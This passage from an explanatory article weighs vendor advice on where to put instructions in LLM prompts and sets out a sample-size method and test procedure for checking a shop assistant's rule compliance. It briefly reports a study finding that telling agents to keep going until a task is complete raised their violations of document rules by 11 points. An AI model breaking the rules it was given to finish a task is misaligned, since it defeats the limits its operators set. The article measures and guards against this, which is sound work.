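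General advice on how to read a prompt looks less promising. Grynets and colleagues added about 1,900 tokens on how to use their specification, including which rules take priority and when to stop and flag a gap. Compliance went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference well within the variation between identical runs.

### What the developers advise

AI companies give conflicting guidance on where instructions should go. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, from April 2025, recommended putting them both before and after a long context, or before it if they appear only once. Anthropic's documentation from the same period recommended putting long documents first and the instructions and question after them, and reported a gain of up to 30 percent from putting the question at the end. Google's guidance for Gemini 3, from late 2025, recommended putting essential constraints in the system instruction or at the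 start of the user message, and specific instructions and questions after any long documents. Companies revise their guidance as they release new models, so developers should check the guidance for the model they are using.

OpenAI's advice to put constraints at both the start and end of a prompt fits the results on restated constraints. The evidence for putting a single copy first is weaker. In the test with a 250-line instruction file, which used a Claude model, the top line had at most a slight advantage.

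The same OpenAI guide recommends telling agents to continue until the task is complete. In tests by Lee and colleagues, such instructions and reminders raised violations of document rules by 11 points. A developer who adds one should therefore test again whether the agent follows the rules, even if none of the rules has moved.

Anthropic's 30 percent figure applies to where the question goes, not to where standing rules go. The shop's prompt already ends with the customer's question, so it follows this part of the advice wherever the rules are. We still don't know whether the rules should come before or after the manual. Eliav found no clear difference between positions for Claude Sonnet 5, but that test didn't include a long document.

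Google recommends the system instruction for constraints, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did follow rules more often when they were there. But Google considers the start of the user message equally good, and Eliav measured the 8.7-point loss in that position.

### Testing placement on one's own prompt

Since the results differ so much between models, the shop should test its own prompt. The main obstacle is sample size. To detect a difference between two compliance rates with different test messages for each version, the number of messages per version is

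$$n = 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p* is each version's compliance rate. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a difference of five points:

| Compliance rates | Messages per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 80% and 85% | 903 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 |

Using the same messages for both versions usually needs fewer. What matters then is *d*, the share of messages on which one version follows the rule and the other breaks it:

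$$n = 7.85\,\frac{d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose moving the rule fixes 10 percent of replies and breaks 5 percent. Then *d* is 0.15, and the shop needs about 470 messages, each sent once to each version. A pilot with 100 messages gives a rough estimate of *d*. If the rates were 80 and 85 percent and the two versions' results were unrelated, *d* would be 0.29, and using the same messages for both versions wouldn't reduce the number of messages needed.

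The shop should use the number of replies as its sample size and analyse rule eight separately. Checking all fifteen rules in each reply does not multiply the sample by fifteen, just as the 12,800 checks in the essay experiment amounted to far fewer independent observations.

The test itself could go as follows:

1. Collect messages that tempt the assistant to break the rule. For rule eight, these are customers who ask what something costs, want a discount or compare two products.
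2. Run about 100 of them with rule eight deleted, and again with rule eight as the only rule. If the two compliance rates are close, work on the wording or the messages before testing placement.
3. Write versions that change one kind of position at a time. Useful ones are rule eight at the top of the list, the whole list after the manual, and the whole list in the user message. Keep the wording and formatting the same.
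4. Run the original prompt twice on all the messages. With 470 messages and a *d* of 0.15, the two runs should rarely differ by more than 3.5 points. A larger gap means that the test is noisier than planned and needs more messages.
5. Run every version on the same messages with the same model settings, in mixed order. Whoever or whatever scores the replies should not know which version produced them.
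6. Count the replies that each new version fixed and those it broke. If it fixed 47 of 470 and broke 23, it gained 5.1 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.
7. Check the other fourteen rules and the quality of the answers, because moving one rule to the top pushes others down.

Comparing three new versions with the original makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. A stricter significance level corrects for this and raises the required sample by about a third, to roughly 630 messages. The shop should then test the winning version against the original on new messages, because the best of several versions usually looks better in the first test than it is. It should also repeat the comparison when it changes models, since putting the constraint in the user message raised compliance for one Qwen model in the essay experiment and, if anything, lowered it for the other.
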